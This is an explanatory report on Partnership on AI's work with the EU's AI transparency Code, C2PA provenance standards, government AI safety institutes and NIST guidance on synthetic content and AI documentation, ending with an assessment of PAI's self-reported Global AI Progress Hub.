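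The Code's drafters were probably right to leave fingerprinting optional. A company that uses it stores a compact description of each file so that it can recognize copies later. Young and colleagues, including PAI's first chair, Eric Horvitz, concluded that fingerprinting was too unreliable for high-confidence results and expensive at scale, though useful to investigators. PAI had asked for an independent evaluation before the drafters dropped any layer. The Code lets companies rely on their own documented tests until recognized benchmarks exist, subject to review by regulators.

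The more important change concerns marking at the model level, which PAI had recommended since 2023. The first draft suggested it, but the drafters later removed it. PAI accepted that a mandate could burden small and open-source developers, but objected to losing a widely supported idea so quickly. The final text encourages developers to build watermarking into their models. The legal duty falls on companies that provide complete AI systems, so a developer that releases only a model can leave marking to others.

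PAI's submission differed partly from what its corporate Partners wanted. Google complained that many provisions in the Code's second draft were disproportionate or lacked a clear basis in the law, while PAI wanted the Code to go further in several places. WITNESS, another Partner, also wanted it to go further, and asked for stronger privacy protections and requirements for models with downloadable weights.

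By November 18, 266 organizations had signed at least one section of the Code, and 103 had signed the section for AI providers, according to European Commission (2026). The 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon and TikTok had not signed, but the law still applies to any generative AI systems they provide in the EU.

Meta's decision to sign the EU's transparency code was a change from its refusal to join a similar EU effort, which PAI had criticized. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, said the company works with both PAI and C2PA on identifying AI-generated content. He also warned that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people. PAI shares this concern and proposes a common icon and more user education.

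The Code would help only partly with the picture of the flooded station. The generator's provider would have to mark it and let people check the marks. The Code encourages platforms to keep the metadata but does not require them to. The duty to add a visible label does not apply to people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes, so the person who made the picture might not have to label it.

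### Criticisms of C2PA

The main privacy objection is that a record of where a file came from can expose the person who made it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA metadata can include a creator's identity and the exact place where a photograph was taken. These details could endanger a person filming police abuse or a journalist's source. Creators can redact only some of them. According to C2PA's own study of possible harms, redacted information may sometimes remain accessible, and governments could misuse the system.

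C2PA replies that its specifications call for people to choose whether to include such information, and that the core standard leaves verified personal identity to separate specifications. This is a reasonable design, but World Privacy Forum notes that companies can build products that override it. The choice could also become less free if audiences come to distrust pictures without credentials, since they may then not believe a picture whose photographer left them out for safety. PAI also advises that disclosure should preserve privacy. Labeling AI images raises fewer of these problems because the record can name the generator and leave out the user.

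Other critics doubt that the records are robust. People can remove them, and a poorly protected camera or program could sign false ones. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA announced in February 2026, addresses the second problem by letting signing certificates reflect how secure a device or program is. A platform can then treat a weakly protected source with more caution. Young and colleagues say an ordinary offline camera still cannot provide high-confidence records. They want cameras to keep their signing keys in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. C2PA has continued to revise the standard, and its guidance from July 2026 refers to version 2.4.

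Watermarks are the usual answer to stripped metadata, but an attacker who can repeatedly test an image against a public detector may learn to remove or forge the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before they open a detector to the public. The EU Code requires public detectors for most images, audio and video that the public may see, and recommends limiting how often people can query them. These limits slow attackers down, but someone with many accounts could get around them.

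## What does PAI do with government AI safety institutes?

PAI mostly gives the institutes advice. It has commented on drafts by NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, and arranged meetings where its Partners could talk to NIST staff. It also joined the American institute's consortium, and the Korean institute has joined PAI. None of this gives PAI a part in the institutes' main work, which is testing advanced AI models.

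### What the institutes can do that PAI cannot

AI safety institutes test models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. They have expert staff and can use sensitive government information that a charity would not normally see. PAI can recommend that companies test for dangerous capabilities, but it does not run the tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. If nobody is defending the network, the test shows what a model can do, but not whether it could breach a company with a good security team. The test is still an outside check on the developer's own judgment. PAI could not run such a test because it has no test network and no known agreement with developers to examine unreleased models.

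Neither the UK institute nor CAISI, its American counterpart, can make a company hand over a model or stop a release, but the wider US government has become more forceful. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.

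CAISI is part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department. It still relies on developers' cooperation, but a developer that refuses a test now has reason to worry about what the rest of the department might do. Outsiders can't easily judge how much CAISI's findings count in the department's decisions. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

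### Members of the same consortium

PAI and the Frontier Model Forum both joined AISIC, the American institute's consortium, when it began in February 2024. NIST wanted the members to help develop guidelines on five subjects, and the working groups followed the same division:

- risk management
- synthetic content, including watermarks
- capability evaluations
- red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
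- safety and security

The Frontier Model Forum said joining would let it learn from and work with others in the field. PAI had the most to offer on synthetic content, since it had published its framework on the subject a year earlier.

It is hard to tell what the consortium produced. NIST published a report on synthetic content, but credited public comments, consultations, and its own staff and guest researchers, without singling out AISIC. PAI commented on that report through the same public process as everyone else, so membership may not have given it much extra influence.

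It is also unclear what happened to the consortium later. The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, yet NIST's announcement of AISIC, last updated in April 2026, still places the consortium under the old institute. If AISIC has stopped working, PAI has lost more than the Forum's largest members have, because those developers can deal with CAISI directly when it tests their models and PAI has no models to test.

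### Advice on synthetic content

PAI's advice to NIST is easier to trace because both organizations published their texts. In early 2024, PAI answered a NIST request for information and held a listening session on synthetic content. NIST then released a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) in April. The draft already distinguished direct from indirect disclosure and listed PAI's synthetic media framework in an appendix.

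Partnership on AI welcomed the distinction in its June comment and noted that NIST's terms mirrored its own. PAI may therefore have influenced NIST most before the draft came out, but this is unproven because NIST had consulted many other people by then.

The US AI Safety Institute announced the final version of NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) on November 20, 2024, as its first guidance on synthetic content, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*. The table compares PAI's main requests with the draft and final texts.

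| Subject | April draft | What PAI asked for in June | November report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect disclosure | Both ideas open the main section | Use the two terms throughout | The terms appear mainly in a new section on labels |
| Main diagram | Divides methods into provenance tracking and detection | Show the two kinds of disclosure | Same basic division |
| Signed metadata | Three paragraphs | A separate, more detailed section | Far more detail, but still within the section on metadata |
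| Types of metadata | A chart of five types | Discuss privacy, security and trust for each type | No chart; privacy and security discussed for metadata in general |
| Effects on people | Short passages on trust | More on social effects, with specific research questions | A new section on how people understand labels |
| Proof that content comes from a real person | A brief mention of asserting ownership | Discuss methods that protect privacy | Discusses authors who sign their own work, but not how to prove that someone is human |

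NIST came closest to what PAI wanted in its treatment of signed metadata. PAI had asked NIST to explain the limitations of signed metadata as well as its benefits. In the draft, NIST wrote that a signature could give people confidence in the contents of the metadata. NIST was more careful in the final report, writing that a signature shows that someone vouched for the information, but that the information may still be wrong.

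NIST also described more ways that signing can fail. In the draft, it had warned that an attacker could trick someone into signing the wrong file. In the final report, it added that a thief might extract the private key from a camera, and that an attacker who breaks into a certificate authority could issue valid certificates under false names. NIST noted that the C2PA standard had been evaluated mainly through C2PA's own study of possible harms, and suggested further analysis, including attempts to break the standard. This advice is also useful to PAI, whose guidance recommends the C2PA standard.

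PAI cannot take sole credit for these additions. NIST lists 48 submissions on the draft, including ones from C2PA, Adobe and Truepic, which all had an interest in how NIST described signed metadata. NIST did not say which comments led to which changes.

NIST accepted PAI's reasoning about disclosure more than its wording. PAI had argued that hidden signals matter because they eventually inform the labels that people see. NIST made much the same point in its final report, calling labels "often the end goal of indirect disclosure methods". But it described direct and indirect disclosure as terms that people sometimes use, and mostly wrote about labels, watermarks and metadata. NIST did not mention in the report that PAI had wanted the two terms to organize the whole subject.

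The new section on labels also covers a problem that matters for both PAI and C2PA. NIST cited research in which provenance information made people trust manipulated media less, as intended. But when the provenance record was incomplete or marked as false, people trusted even honest media less than when they saw no record. If that effect is common, a platform could do harm by displaying every record it finds, including faulty ones.

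PAI had suggested related research on how often real files carry forged signals, such as a fake C2PA label, and on whether labels work better than tools like community notes, which let a platform's users add context to a post. It had proposed ARIA, a NIST program for assessing AI's effects on people and society, as a partner for this research. NIST did recommend studying how often people remove or forge watermarks in practice, but its section on labels does not discuss the comparison with community notes or mention ARIA.

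NIST's final report discusses the case studies that PAI had collected from supporters of its framework, including OpenAI, Adobe and the BBC. Although this was not on PAI's list of requests, it is the firmest evidence of PAI's influence. The BBC had used AI to replace the faces of interviewees who needed to stay anonymous, and told viewers so in both the narration and captions. NIST concluded that combining spoken and visual notices may help the audience, and that companies can reduce risks by giving new provenance tools to trusted users first.

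NIST warned readers that the organizations had reported on themselves. Even so, the case studies gave the agency examples it might not have collected on its own. Such examples are probably the most useful thing PAI can offer a government office with technical staff, because PAI knows newsrooms, charities and ordinary businesses that use AI and can persuade them to describe their experience with it.

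### Advice on AI documentation

PAI tried something similar in early 2026 with the documents that describe an AI model and its training data. A company that buys a model needs these documents to judge whether the model suits its purpose and meets its legal duties. NIST was preparing a "zero draft" on them, which is a complete proposal for a standard that NIST hands to an outside standards body to develop further.

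PAI arranged a listening session between its Enterprise Steering Committee and NIST. PAI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) reports three conclusions. Documentation should combine common templates with "profiles" that adapt them to a field such as finance or health care. It should also use plain language and include examples. NIST should try the framework with companies outside the technology industry before finishing it.

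*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is NIST's first full draft, published in July 2026. It contains templates for models and datasets, which can be extended through profiles. It also includes guidance on making documents easy to understand and on the tradeoff between detail and clarity.

The match on profiles is not evidence of PAI's influence, because PAI credits NIST with the idea. The guidance on clarity agrees with what PAI's committee said, but almost anyone advising on public documents would ask for clear language. Showing that the session changed the draft would require NIST's text from before the meeting or an explanation from its staff. NIST has said it may acknowledge significant contributions in the final version, and a mention of PAI there would be better evidence than these similarities.

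The third conclusion has had less influence. NIST describes a process with several rounds of public input, but no stage where companies try the draft in their daily work. PAI could organize such a trial itself. It has Partners outside the technology industry, and NIST would probably learn more from a few completed documents from a bank or a hospital than from another meeting.

The draft also omits complete AI systems, which may add filters, search tools and other software to a model. It covers only models and datasets, but many businesses need documentation for the whole system. A bank, for example, could receive excellent documentation for the model inside its customer service program and still know little about the program. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation for whole systems is not yet mature enough to standardize. In its account of the session, PAI complained that AI benchmarks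 have a similar gap because they focus on the model, while a business wants to know how its whole system performs.

Other organizations also had access to NIST. NIST invites any organization to propose a listening session, and anyone could comment on the July draft until September 16. The agency plans to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee and its international counterpart take up the proposal, NIST will be one of many participants, and others may rewrite the parts that PAI likes.

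### The Korean institute as a Partner

The Korea AI Safety Institute, which evaluates the risks of AI models and develops ways to reduce them, joined PAI as a member in 2025. Usually, PAI takes part in a government's program instead. According to PAI, Minn Seok Choi, the institute's assistant director for policy and cooperation, said the institute hoped to contribute Korea's experience and learn from other Partners.

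The partnership lets the institute take part in PAI's discussions with companies and civil society groups. PAI has not announced any joint testing or exchange of confidential results under the partnership. Partners do not have to adopt PAI's guidance, so the institute's membership does not make that guidance Korean policy.

The institute may still benefit from the nine other organizations that joined PAI alongside it. They include Resaro, a business that builds tools for testing AI; Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs evaluations; and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety from Beijing and Singapore. A government tester can learn from such groups about methods and about problems in countries where it has few contacts.

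The Korean institute is the only AI safety institute known to be a PAI Partner. PAI has no known similar tie with the UK institute or CAISI, and no known formal agreement with the international network through which the institutes cooperate. PAI can meet their staff at conferences and answer their requests for comment, as can many other nonprofits.

### Can voluntary reports do the work of tests?

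PAI's newest project, the Global AI Progress Hub, is an attempt to find out whether organizations keep their promises. Partnership on AI (2026) announced it on July 6, during the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations meeting. PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, co-led the meeting's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

PAI has invited organizations to record in the Hub what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, how much progress they have made and what effect the work has had. PAI will use the records for an annual report called "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress". The Hub is also supposed to follow up on actions that come out of international summits. It will open to the public in spring 2027.

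Finlay said the field has plenty of principles but lacks proof, and called for "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. She is right about the problem, but organizations will supply the Hub's information themselves, and PAI's announcement does not explain how anyone will verify it.

For example, an AI developer could truthfully record in the Hub that it tests every new model for hacking ability. The public would then know that the company has a procedure, but not whether the procedure works or how dangerous the latest model is. An outside tester has to run the model to find out how dangerous it is, as the UK institute does on its simulated networks. A company's report may also miss a danger that its staff never looked for, or leave out a result that would embarrass the company.

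An evaluation of a model's hacking skills cannot show whether the company later strengthened its safeguards, consulted the workers affected by a new product, or kept a promise to label synthetic media. Someone has to follow the company's conduct over months or years to find out, and few government institutes have that job. The Hub could do it well if organizations state their goals in advance and report their failures too.

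Organizations that are proud of their record also have more reason to take part than those that have done little, so an annual report based on volunteers would make the whole field look better than it is. PAI could reduce this bias by naming the organizations it invited and those that declined.

PAI will have to assess some of its own funders. Partners are helping to pay for the project and supplied early material for the Hub. One contributor, BBC StoryWorks, is part of the BBC, whose research director chairs PAI's board. PAI describes the annual report as independent and says people from several sectors will guide its methods. That claim of independence would be more convincing if reviewers with no financial tie to PAI could examine the entries and publish their disagreements.

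PAI could improve on self-reporting without its own testing laboratory by asking for evidence with each claim, such as a government institute's published test or an outside auditor's report. For example, the companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September promised to let independent auditors assess them. The Hub could record whether each audit took place, who conducted it and how much of it the company published.
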